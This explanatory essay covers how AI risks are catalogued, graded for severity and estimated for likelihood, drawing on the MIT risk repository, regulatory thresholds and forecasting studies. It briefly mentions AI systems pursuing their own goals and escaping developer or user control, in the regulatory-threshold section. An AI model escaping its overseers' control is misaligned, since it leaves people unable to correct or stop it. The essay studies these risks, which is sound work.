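The MIT team accepted only English-language documents that classify risks across several sectors and locations. After registering its research plan, it added a rule excluding documents about a single category of risk, such as a paper only about types of unfair decision-making. Even a detailed study of this kind contributes no entries, and the risk it covers gets into the repository only if a broader framework includes it. This puts subjects with a large specialist literature at a disadvantage.

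The categories are also divided unevenly. Discrimination and toxicity has three subdomains, while malware, autonomous weapons and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons all share one. People in the experiments judged a branch to be more important after researchers split it in two, so the uneven division could make discrimination look larger and weapons smaller.

The team's starting framework also favored some risks, but it did not keep the others out. In their 2021 report, Weidinger and colleagues excluded risks that depend on capabilities several years away or on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). The six risk areas that the MIT team took from the 2022 version had no obvious place for an AI system pursuing its own goals. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that starting from an existing framework creates a particular "lens". They changed the framework when entries didn't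 fit, and they added a seventh domain for the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. In the 2025 revision, that domain held 26 percent of all entries, more than any other.

The authors are less neutral in their commentary than in the database. In 2025 they called some areas underexplored relative to "their importance", which implies a view of how important those areas are. In *Patterns* they write that the right balance between risks before and after deployment depends on evidence about frequency and severity, which is beyond the scope of their review. They also recommend in that article that companies use the taxonomies to "inform resource allocation decisions".

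So the repository is not neutral in any strong sense, but ratings wouldn't change that. The experts in the survey rated the same 24 subdomains, and their ratings inherited any imbalance in them. Ratings are more explicit, though. A reader who thinks the experts overestimated a risk can challenge the figure and ask for their reasons, whereas few readers will notice that weapons have one heading and discrimination and toxicity have three.

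### A catalog and a separate page of ratings

When the MIT team released the repository in August 2024, Thompson told VentureBeat that after the next phase of research the team should be able to say which risks experts were most concerned about, and why. The team surveyed experts from September to November 2025, published the results in June 2026 and gave them their own page. The page uses the repository's subdomains, so readers can match the ratings to the catalog. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page describes the database and the expert ratings as parts of a single workstream, so they are two products of the same project.

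This arrangement fully resolves the concern about fidelity, because each quotation in the repository stays as its author wrote it and the experts are responsible for the ratings. It also removes most of the labor, since the experts rated 24 subdomains instead of 1,725 entries. It helps considerably with the concern about values, because readers who reject the experts' judgments can ignore them and still use the catalog.

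The experts rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors is to each risk, but their severity estimates don't vary by sector, so the ratings account for context only in part. Base rates are still missing, and the estimates could still seem more precise than they are, although a separate page gives the team more room to explain these problems than a spreadsheet column would.

A reader who looks up the CBRN entry and then turns to the expert survey will find one rating for the whole subdomain of cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Because that rating covers both new malware and nerve gas, the reader can't tell from it which is more likely or how much worse one would be than the other.

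## Defining severity: scales and thresholds

Rating malware and nerve gas on the same scale requires deciding how much financial damage is as bad as a given number of deaths. Risk analysts record such decisions in a severity scale, a set of ordered levels from trivial to disastrous. To build one, they choose which kinds of harm to include and how many levels to use, then anchor each level with amounts or examples so that raters mean roughly the same thing by "severe".

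An organization chooses its severity scales and thresholds before it rates any risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) places these choices in the planning stage of risk management and notes that planning determines which impacts get the most emphasis. For example, a bank that measures severity only in dollars will give a low rating to a chatbot that encourages a customer to self-harm, even if its staff apply the scale carefully.

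### Where the survey's scale came from

The MIT team's 2025 expert survey used ten kinds of harm from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Hoffmann and Frase (2023) drew them up in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* after CSET had spent a year annotating about 100 AI incidents. Five are tangible, meaning an outsider can observe and verify them: physical harm, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five are intangible: harmful content, unequal treatment, and violations of human or civil rights, democratic norms or privacy.

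The annotators agreed most often about deaths and less often about intangible harm. In one incident they reviewed, a Scottish soccer club's AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed much of the match. Some people would call that a disappointment, and others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

Hoffmann and Frase left severity to later work. Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote a severity scale for the ten kinds of harm, with measurable criteria where he could find them. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how he used it to grade reported incidents. The MIT team adapted the CSET and Mylius material into a rubric for its survey.

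### Ten kinds of harm, five levels

The full rubric in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* has fifty cells. These are four of its ten columns, slightly shortened:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under \$10,000 | Slight irregularities | Contained breach of basic data |
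| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | \$10,000 to \$1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | \$1 million to \$100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | \$100 million to \$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting more than 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance |
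| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | \$100 billion to more than \$10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

The money column is the easiest to apply. Up to \$10 billion, each level's upper limit is a hundred times that of the level below, so an expert whose estimate is wrong by a factor of three will often still choose the right level. The other columns need more interpretation. For example, an attack that blinded 10,000 people and killed nobody would fit the description of "minor" physical harm, but a rater who took "casualties" to include the injured would call it "severe".

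The money column also has a gap. "Severe" ends at \$10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at \$100 billion, so a \$50 billion loss fits neither. In the first draft, "catastrophic" started at \$10 billion. Six experts then tested the survey, thinking aloud as they filled it in, and objected that this was too low compared with the other severity levels. Some risks were already causing more damage than that every year. The team raised the lower limit of "catastrophic" but left the upper limit of "severe" unchanged. It decided against adding a sixth level because raters already had enough to think about, but extending "severe" to \$100 billion would have closed the gap without one.

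Some survey answers fell into this gap. One participant thought that even with sensible precautions it would be extremely hard to keep the damage from biased AI under \$20 billion a year. The scale has no level for a \$20 billion loss, but the survey asked about harm over five years, and the total for that period would be \$100 billion, which counts as catastrophic. Two experts with identical estimates could therefore give different answers if one considered a single year and the other added up all five.

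Another participant asked what the harm should be compared with. Their example was a statistical estimate of kidney function that is less accurate for some groups of patients. It makes their kidneys look healthier than they are, so fewer of them receive transplants, which the participant said causes dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. Without the estimate, doctors might have relied on an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance wouldn't cover. A rater who counts every death linked to the estimate will choose a higher severity level than one who counts only the deaths that the alternative would have prevented. The rubric has thresholds for the number of deaths but no rule for which deaths to count.

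### When the columns don't match

The columns are much harder to compare with each other. At the top of "substantial", 99 deaths correspond to \$100 million, or about \$1 million per death. At the bottom of "catastrophic", a million deaths correspond to \$100 billion, or \$100,000 per death. The US Department of Transportation uses a value of more than \$13 million per death when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that value, \$100 billion is equivalent to fewer than 8,000 deaths, which is "severe" in the rubric's physical column.

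The mismatch is probably larger for harms that have no price. "Authoritarian lock-in", meaning a dictatorship that nobody can remove, is on the same level as one million deaths, though the survey team suggests that it might belong closer to 100 million. Election interference is rated "minor", along with a city-wide power outage. The infrastructure column gives "multiple countries without power" as its example of a catastrophic collapse but sets no minimum duration. In April 2025, a blackout unrelated to AI hit nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal, and engineers had restored most of the supply by the next morning. Under a literal reading of the rubric, that blackout would have the same severity rating as a million deaths.

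Mylius wrote that his levels measure severity within each kind of harm and that he did not claim they were equivalent across kinds. For the survey, they had to be roughly equivalent, because each expert rated a risk as a whole. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey, explains on its results page that experts were to use the highest applicable level when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. If an AI system leaks the records of two million people and nobody loses money or gets hurt, the leak is "negligible" in the money and physical columns but "severe" in the privacy column. Under this rule it is rated "severe", the same level as an attack that kills 10,000 people. The rule favors columns with less demanding anchors, and a risk that touches many columns has more chances to reach a high level.

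The team acknowledges most of these problems. It says that experts may have concentrated on harms that were easy to quantify, and that fixing the anchors would take a separate Delphi study (several rounds of anonymous expert ratings) to agree on a scale. It used the best rubric it could find, which was reasonable for a survey that had to cover everything from profanity to pandemics. The rubric is good enough to separate a thousand-dollar loss from a billion-dollar one, but it is much less reliable for judging whether a risk that mainly threatens privacy is worse than one that mainly threatens lives.

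The scale has no column for AI systems, which left experts unsure how to rate AI welfare. It has no column for animals either, and the environmental column covers extinction and habitat loss but not the suffering or death of individual animals. If a faulty AI ventilation system killed a million chickens worth \$3 each, a rater would have to record it as \$3 million in property damage. The team says its study probably undercounts risks to animals for this reason.

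### Grading incidents that have happened

A scale should be easier to apply to past events than to future ones, since the harm is already known. CSET's first attempt defined its levels only in words and had two people annotate each incident. According to the definitions on the AI Incident Database site, "moderate" harm meant that people were injured or nearly injured, and "severe" harm meant that a small number were, or nearly were, gravely injured or killed. A self-driving car that just missed a pedestrian could therefore get the same grade as one that killed somebody. Treating near misses this way is useful for preventing the next accident, but it makes the grades unsuitable for measuring how much harm AI has done.

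In the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which grew out of Mylius's work, a large language model grades only the harm that reports describe. In the 2025 version, the model first summarized the news reports about an incident and listed the harms. It then rated the severity of those harms in a separate step, without seeing the original articles, because Mylius had found that journalists' commentary led to mistakes. His spot checks suggested that about 20 percent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, more often for intangible harms than for quantified ones.

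The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now covers about 1,600 incidents and lists thirteen kinds of harm, with psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation among the later additions. It grades an incident "negligible" for any kind of harm that the incident's reports don't mention, so a low grade can mean either that little harm occurred or that the harm went unreported.

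The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of the grading. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on ten incidents and rated each for ten kinds of harm, making 100 pairs of ratings. The team measured their agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, E_{ij}}$$

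Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of cases in which one reviewer chose level $i$ and the other chose level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. Because the formula squares the distance between the two levels, a disagreement of three levels counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one. The result is 1 when the reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict.

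The reviewers' kappa was 0.31, conventionally only "fair" agreement, which means their squared disagreement was 69 percent of what chance would have produced. Kappa may understate their agreement a little. Most incidents cause only a few kinds of harm, so the reviewers probably agreed on many "negligible" ratings, and agreement on a level that nearly everyone chooses raises kappa very little. Even so, agreement was low for people with relevant training who read the same reports of past events and used the same instructions.

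Several of the eight language models tested matched or exceeded 0.31. The team concluded that automated grading can approach the reliability of expert review, which is true but sets a low bar. The comparison also favored the models, because the team compared the two humans with each other but compared each model with the consensus the humans reached after discussing their differences. A fairer test would compare the model and a third person with that consensus. The models also varied in consistency. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the best three models on severity, but across all the classification tasks it repeated its own answers only 69 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

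The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) relies on whoever reports an AI incident to grade its severity. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items for a report, and severity is one of the seven mandatory ones. The submitter, who may be a victim, a regulator or an employee of the company responsible, chooses among hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. The number of deaths and the amount of money lost are optional, so readers may have no figure to check a "serious" rating against. Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to try the framework, but they don't test whether two submitters would choose the same level.

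The levels come from the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and an incident is one that has caused harm. An incident is serious if, for example, somebody dies. It is a disaster if it disrupts a community or society and may exceed that group's capacity to cope using its own resources. Whether an incident counts as a disaster therefore depends on who is affected as well as how many. Fifty deaths might overwhelm a small island's only hospital but strain a large city only briefly. This definition is sensible for deciding who needs outside help, but nobody can convert a disaster rating into the MIT survey's levels without knowing where the event took place.

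### One line instead of five levels

Companies and lawmakers often avoid grading every risk. They draw a single line and require special precautions only for harms that could cross it.

OpenAI sets a threshold for severity in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. The April 2025 version defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability under the framework only if the capability could plausibly cause harm on that scale and OpenAI can measure it. The capability must also add something that people couldn't already do without AI, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI used these criteria to choose three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves.

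The number of deaths matters mostly when OpenAI chooses which categories to list. After that, its decisions about a particular model depend on what the model can do, such as whether it could help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI can test that before release, but it could only guess at the number of victims.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a much lower threshold. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than \$1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of the ways the law lists: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as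 murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. If a medical chatbot's bad advice killed 60 patients, the deaths would exceed the law's threshold but fall outside its definition, because bad medical advice is not on the list.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured. Amendments in 2026 replaced this with California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its threshold of 50 people, so developers won't have to apply two different thresholds.

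The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, names risks without quantifying them. Signatories must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. They must also look for other large-scale risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and they write their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. Although the EU code includes manipulation, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025 and handles it under other policies.

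The AI Act sets a low threshold for reporting harm after it occurs. One death is enough to make an incident "serious", and so is an infringement of the laws that protect fundamental rights. The infringement test is far harder to apply because, according to *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, it requires testable definitions that officials rarely write in advance.

| Line | Deaths or injuries | Money | Harm counted over |
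| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | Serious harm to property, no amount | One incident |
| California SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than \$1 billion | One incident |
| New York RAISE Act, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than \$1 billion | One incident |
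| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No stated period |
| MIT survey, "catastrophic" | More than 1 million deaths | \$100 billion or more | Five years |
| EU Code of Practice, systemic risks | No number | No number | No stated period |

The threshold for "catastrophic" is 51 people in California and a million deaths in the MIT survey. The survey team mentions a forecasting tournament that set it at 800 million deaths. A headline about the probability of an AI catastrophe means little unless readers know which definition it uses.

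The thresholds also differ in how much financial damage they equate with one casualty. California's figures equate to \$20 million per person killed or seriously injured. If OpenAI's "thousands" means 2,000 people and its "hundreds of billions" means \$200 billion, its figure is \$100 million per person, a thousand times the \$100,000 per death at the bottom of the survey's top level. Nobody intended these ratios as prices, but they affect which harms cross the threshold first. A deadly attack will usually qualify before an expensive one under OpenAI's definition, while the reverse is true under the survey's rubric.

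### Many small harms

A threshold for single incidents can miss harm that is very large in total. Suppose criminals use AI voice cloning to steal \$5,000 from each of 400,000 people. The victims lose \$2 billion, twice the threshold in SB 53. But each theft is a separate incident far below that threshold, and the law would probably not apply even if a court treated them all as one incident, because humans are directing the fraud. OpenAI's threshold is about a hundred times the total loss. On the survey's rubric, each theft is "negligible", though the whole fraud is "severe".

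If $h_i$ is the harm from incident $i$ and $\tau$ is the threshold, the amount of harm that the rule covers is

$$M = \sum_i h_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[h_i > \tau]$$

where the last term is 1 for an incident above the threshold and 0 for any other. With 400,000 thefts of \$5,000 and a threshold of \$1 billion, $M$ is zero. It would still be zero with 40 million thefts.

Lawmakers have good reasons to accept this. Fraud, discrimination and privacy breaches are already illegal in many places, and the new laws deal with dangers that older ones don't cover well. It is also easier to tell whether one event killed more than 50 people than how much of a national rise in fraud is due to AI. OpenAI's requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy reflects a similar view that society has time to respond to a problem that grows slowly. That argument is less convincing when the harm is hard to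 notice until it is large, or when the people who could stop it are profiting from it.

The EU's AI Act leaves more room to count gradual harm. Its definition of systemic risk includes effects on society as a whole and refers to a model's reach, so a regulator could count damage spread across millions of users. But a company can't tell in advance how much of this damage is too much, and it has some freedom to decide that in its own favor.

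Like the American laws, incident grading misses cumulative harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that its tracker rates individual events and so misses harms that build up across many of them, such as the loss of jobs to automation. In an earlier version of the *AI Incident Tracker*, only one incident scored above "negligible" for direct environmental damage, though data centers use electricity and water every day without producing an event that anyone would report. The survey asked about five years of harm instead of single incidents, so it could take such damage into account, and its experts rated environmental harm as far from negligible. They may still have underrated gradual changes, since the team suspects that people can more easily picture a security disaster reaching a high level of severity than a slow economic or social shift.

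Adding up severity levels doesn't correct for this, because nobody can tell how many "negligible" thefts equal a "severe" one without returning to the dollar amounts. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) proposes a method that uses amounts instead. An analyst chooses a question, such as how many people self-driving vehicles have injured, and two periods to compare. A language model then searches an incident database for incidents that fit the question and estimates upper and lower bounds for the harm in each. The result is a trend in total harm, which a regulator could compare with a yearly limit. The paper compares the model with human raters only on whether an incident fits the question, so its tests don't show how accurate the harm estimates are. The total is also only a minimum, because it leaves out unreported harm.

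## Estimating likelihood

Estimating a probability requires an event that will either happen or not, such as a leak of customer records from a particular company before the end of 2027. Some catalog entries, like those on "competitive dynamics" (races between AI developers or between states) in the MIT repository, describe conditions instead. The probability that AI companies compete is 100 percent, which doesn't show how much harm to expect.

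### From an entry to a scenario

To get a useful likelihood for this entry, an analyst first has to turn it into a scenario. That takes five decisions:

1. Choose an outcome. A race could lead to many kinds of harm. One is a destructive worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer and wipes or locks the data it finds. The outcome here is at least one worm that causes \$10 billion or more in damage.
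2. Connect the condition to the outcome. A developer cuts its safety tests short to release a model before a rival does. The tests would have revealed that the model can write powerful attack code, and criminals use it to build the worm.
3. Set a period, such as the calendar year 2027.
4. State the safeguards. In this scenario, anyone can download the model, and its developer hasn't trained it to refuse requests for attack code.
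5. Decide what evidence would settle the question. Outsiders can't easily prove that a rival's launch date made a company skip tests, but they may be able to check whether it ran the tests that its own published policy requires.

The analyst can now ask how likely criminals are to cause at least \$10 billion in damage in 2027 with a worm they built using a downloadable model whose developer skipped required tests.

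Changing any of these decisions can greatly change the answer. If an event has a 13 percent chance of happening each year, and the years are independent, it has about a 50 percent chance within five years. A reader who compares a yearly figure for one risk with a five-year figure for another could easily rank them in the wrong order.

The question is now precise, but it covers only a small part of the original entry. A race could also lead to a faulty medical system or a military accident, and each would need its own scenario. The analyst also cannot simply add up the results across a catalog, because the worm belongs under both cyberattacks and competitive dynamics and would be counted twice.

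### Harm that involves AI and harm that AI adds

Even a precise scenario does not specify what to compare it with. In June 2026, Vasco Grilo raised this problem in a comment on Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post announcing the MIT expert survey. He wondered how much the experts' probabilities would change if the questions covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. He suggested that if they barely changed, AI might not have increased the risks at all, and people might associate AI with every risk because it is becoming part of nearly everything.

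The probability that AI adds is a difference between two worlds:

$$\Delta = P(H \mid \text{AI}) - P(H \mid \text{no AI})$$

Suppose a computer worm that causes \$10 billion in damage has a 12 percent chance of appearing in a given year without AI. If every criminal later writes code with an AI assistant and the chance stays at 12 percent, the chance of such a worm involving AI is also 12 percent, even though AI has not made the worm more likely.

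The MIT survey can't settle Grilo's question. Its experts rated each risk once assuming that organizations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. AI exists in both scenarios, so the difference between the two ratings estimates how much those efforts would reduce the risk, not how much risk AI adds.

A smaller survey, in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), did ask for a baseline. It asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) how likely a \$10 billion worm was in 2026 if AI didn't improve any further. It also asked them to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop "elite exploits" within three months. An elite exploit is attack code that spreads without any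 action by the user, takes control of the machine and works on widely used software.

The median expert's probability rose to 41 percent, about 3.5 times the baseline, and the median superforecaster's rose to 15 percent, about three times the baseline. That puts the baselines near 12 and 5 percent, so AI would add about 29 percentage points according to the experts and 10 according to the superforecasters. Both groups were estimating the probability if AI had the new capability and anyone could download the model and use it without safeguards, so their estimates were not forecasts of what would happen in 2026.

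"Without AI" can mean different things. Halstead and Righetti's baseline includes the AI available in 2025. The nonprofit SaferAI, whose risk models appear below, uses a baseline in which attackers get no meaningful help from AI. An attack possible only with a 2025 model therefore counts as part of the baseline in the first study and as an effect of AI in the second.

### What incident records can anchor

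The simplest estimate of likelihood is a count of past events divided by the years in which they could have happened. Since 2009, two data-destroying worms have each caused at least \$1 billion in damage: WannaCry and NotPetya, both in 2017. Halstead and Righetti therefore put the yearly chance of such a worm at about 13 percent. They estimate the damage at roughly \$1 billion for WannaCry and \$10 billion for NotPetya, an average of around \$1 billion a year.

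With only two events, the rate depends heavily on how analysts count them. Both worms used attack code that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. Attackers used it twice within two months. Counting the leak as one episode lowers the yearly chance to about 6 percent. The yearly chance of a worm that causes \$10 billion in damage is also about 6 percent, because only NotPetya was that large. That figure is close to the superforecasters' baseline and half that of the experts.

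The record also omits near misses. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours. Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worst-case version of either worm could have caused damage on the order of \$100 billion, ten times the largest recorded loss.

A record with no attacks still puts an upper bound on their likelihood. If nobody has carried out a certain kind of attack in 20 years, a yearly chance above about 14 percent is hard to believe, because 20 years without an attack would then happen less than 5 percent of the time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that the absence of biological attacks in recent years sets such a bound. But 14 percent is a very loose bound for a catastrophe, and it applies to the future only if attackers don't become more capable.

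Analysts have much more data on frequent harms than on rare ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds many incidents of AI misuse, rapid growth in their number and strong evidence of cyberattacks and fraud. But a rising count doesn't prove that AI is becoming more dangerous to use. If incidents double while the number of users triples, the rate per user falls by a third.

Reporting bias is harder to correct. Some harms go unreported, and records usually leave out failed attempts too. To estimate the chance that a cyberattack succeeds, an analyst needs the number of attempts, but criminals rarely publicize their failures and many victims hide attacks to protect their reputations. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, faced reporting bias when they looked up how often ransomware victims pay to unlock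 their files. Two companies that track payments put the share at around 30 percent. A survey by the security firm Sophos put it at 56 percent or more, possibly because it asked companies about their worst attack. The SaferAI team chose 30 percent. The higher figure would have nearly doubled its estimate of the average ransom.

### What forecasters expect

When there is little or no record, researchers can ask people to estimate probabilities. The best-known attempt for catastrophic risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and debate. The institute gave participants incentives to predict accurately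 and to write explanations that improved other people's predictions.

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that, for all causes combined, the median expert saw a 20 percent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster saw chances of 9 percent and 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* gives medians of 3 percent for experts and 0.38 percent for superforecasters. The experts' median was therefore about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe in general and about eight times theirs for extinction from AI.

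*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the two groups' forecasts barely converged after months of argument, and that the largest disagreement was about AI. The paper calls this puzzling because the participants had incentives to persuade each other and exchanged millions of words. Averaging the two groups' forecasts would hide the disagreement, so a catalog that used them should print both figures.

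Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI won it in July 2025. This is a good reason to doubt their view of how fast AI would improve. It is a weaker reason to doubt their extinction forecasts, because someone can underestimate AI's progress in mathematics and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

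The worm survey's participants also expected slower progress. The median expert thought AI would make elite exploits widely achievable in 2031, and the median superforecaster said 2029. In April 2026, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model that turned flaws in Firefox into working attack code 181 times. The company's earlier model had done this twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti don't think Mythos has met their definition, since Anthropic hasn't released a version without strong safeguards, but they say the forecasts now look conservative.

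The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, described in *Introducing LEAP*, is a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public that began in 2025. Its repeated rounds make it easier to see when opinions go out of date. In early results, experts expected major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about their speed and scale. In 2026, the institute repeated a first-round question for the first time, as it reports in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

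The panel's first report misstated what its percentages meant. The institute had asked panelists what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events. It then presented the average answer, 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress. But if progress is obviously rapid, nearly everyone will choose that description, and if it is obviously slow, almost nobody will. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 23 percent chance might therefore predict a share of zero, the most likely result, or 23 percent, the average of the possible results. The institute revised the report after readers objected.

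A later round, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, came closer to addressing Grilo's problem. The institute asked about a catastrophe from any source that kills more than 10 percent of humanity, and separately about one that AI directly causes. The two answers show how much of the danger people attribute to AI. They don't show whether AI raises the total, because AI might also prevent disasters, perhaps by helping scientists develop vaccines faster. The institute also asked about losses from cybercrime and the decline of democracy in the ten largest economies, so forecasters can address political and social risks too, as long as the question specifies an outcome that somebody can check.

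How a question is asked can matter as much as who answers it. Halstead and Righetti's participants also divided the total damage from worms in 2026 into ranges and gave each range a probability. These answers implied expected damage, without further AI progress, of about \$15 billion for the median expert and about \$10 billion for the median superforecaster. The same participants' answers to the question about a single \$10 billion worm implied only \$2.4 billion and \$990 million.

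Tiny probabilities of enormous losses probably explain much of the gap. The median expert put a 0.095 percent chance on damage of between \$1 trillion and \$10 trillion. That range alone adds between \$950 million and \$9.5 billion to the expected damage, and few people can tell whether they think a chance is 0.095 percent or 0.01 percent. Halstead and Righetti found the higher totals implausible and gave more weight to their other methods. Because each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 people, they advise reading all their results as rough orders of magnitude.

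### How a risk model works

Instead of asking for one overall number, a risk model divides a scenario into parts that are easier to estimate. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI built nine such models of cyberattacks. One concerns criminal groups of about ten people who break into small companies, copy their data, lock their files and demand a ransom. The expected harm per year is

$$R = N \times A \times P \times D$$

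where $N$ is the number of groups, $A$ is the number of attacks each group attempts per year, $P$ is the chance that an attack succeeds, and $D$ is the damage from a successful attack. For a world without useful AI, the team estimated ten groups, 200 attacks per group, a 6.4 percent chance of success and about \$0.8 million in damage, for a total of \$102 million a year.

The damage consists of \$650,000 in recovery costs and \$165,000 in ransom, assuming that 30 percent of victims pay an average of \$550,000.

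To estimate the chance of success, the team took the attack steps from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of hackers' tactics, so an unweighted list can be the starting point for a quantitative estimate. The team estimated that attackers who had already gained access had a 65 percent chance of moving through the company's network, a 90 percent chance of collecting its data, a 90 percent chance of keeping control of their software from outside and an 80 percent chance of locking the files. The chance of all four steps succeeding is 42 percent. Including the remaining steps, such as gaining that access, lowers it to 6.4 percent.

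Multiplying the steps is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

$$P = P(s_1) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1) \times \dots \times P(s_n \mid s_1, \dots, s_{n-1})$$

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out, for biological attacks, that multiplying the success rates of the steps gives the exact overall probability if each rate is conditional on success in the earlier steps. Suppose half of all criminal groups are skilled enough to complete two difficult steps and the other half can complete neither. Each step has a 50 percent success rate across all groups, and multiplying those rates gives 25 percent. The right answer is 50 percent, because every group that completes the first step also completes the second.

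The SaferAI team checked its baseline against known ransom payments. If every ransomware criminal earned about as much as the members of these ten groups, victims worldwide would pay roughly \$600 million a year. The analytics company Chainalysis counted \$813 million in 2024. This suggests the estimated ransoms are on the right scale, but the comparison doesn't cover recovery costs, which make up most of the estimated damage.

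### Carrying uncertainty through the model

A single total would not show how unsure the team was about each factor, so the estimators gave a best guess, a low value and a high value for each one. The team fitted a range of possible values to these answers, then used a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. A computer drew one value from each range, multiplied them and did this 100,000 times to produce a spread of possible totals. The table gives the estimated yearly damage in the small-company scenario when attackers have AI. The tests mentioned in it are Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks that the team used to measure AI's abilities.

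| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best models of late 2025 | \$8.8 million | \$103 million | \$1.7 billion |
| A model that can do every task in both tests | \$30 million | \$196 million | \$2.9 billion |

For the models of late 2025, the high end of the range is about 200 times the low end. On the MIT survey's severity scale, the range runs from "substantial" to "severe". The most likely value is almost the same as the \$102 million baseline, but the comparison is misleading because the team calculated the baseline by multiplication, not simulation.

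The ranges in the table come from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. SaferAI also surveyed nine human experts on this scenario, which took eight weeks and cost \$10,000, according to the group's post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. Because these estimates are multiplied together, the increase in total risk calculated from the humans' answers could be more than ten times as large. SaferAI had only simulated experts for the other eight scenarios, so those results may be too low.

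The simulated results were also odd in two of the nine scenarios, where access to the AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce the harm. The simulated experts argued that clumsy AI tools could get in the way of skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average by removing some of the very high values. At least part of the reduction therefore comes from the method rather than from any effect of AI.

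### Steps or totals

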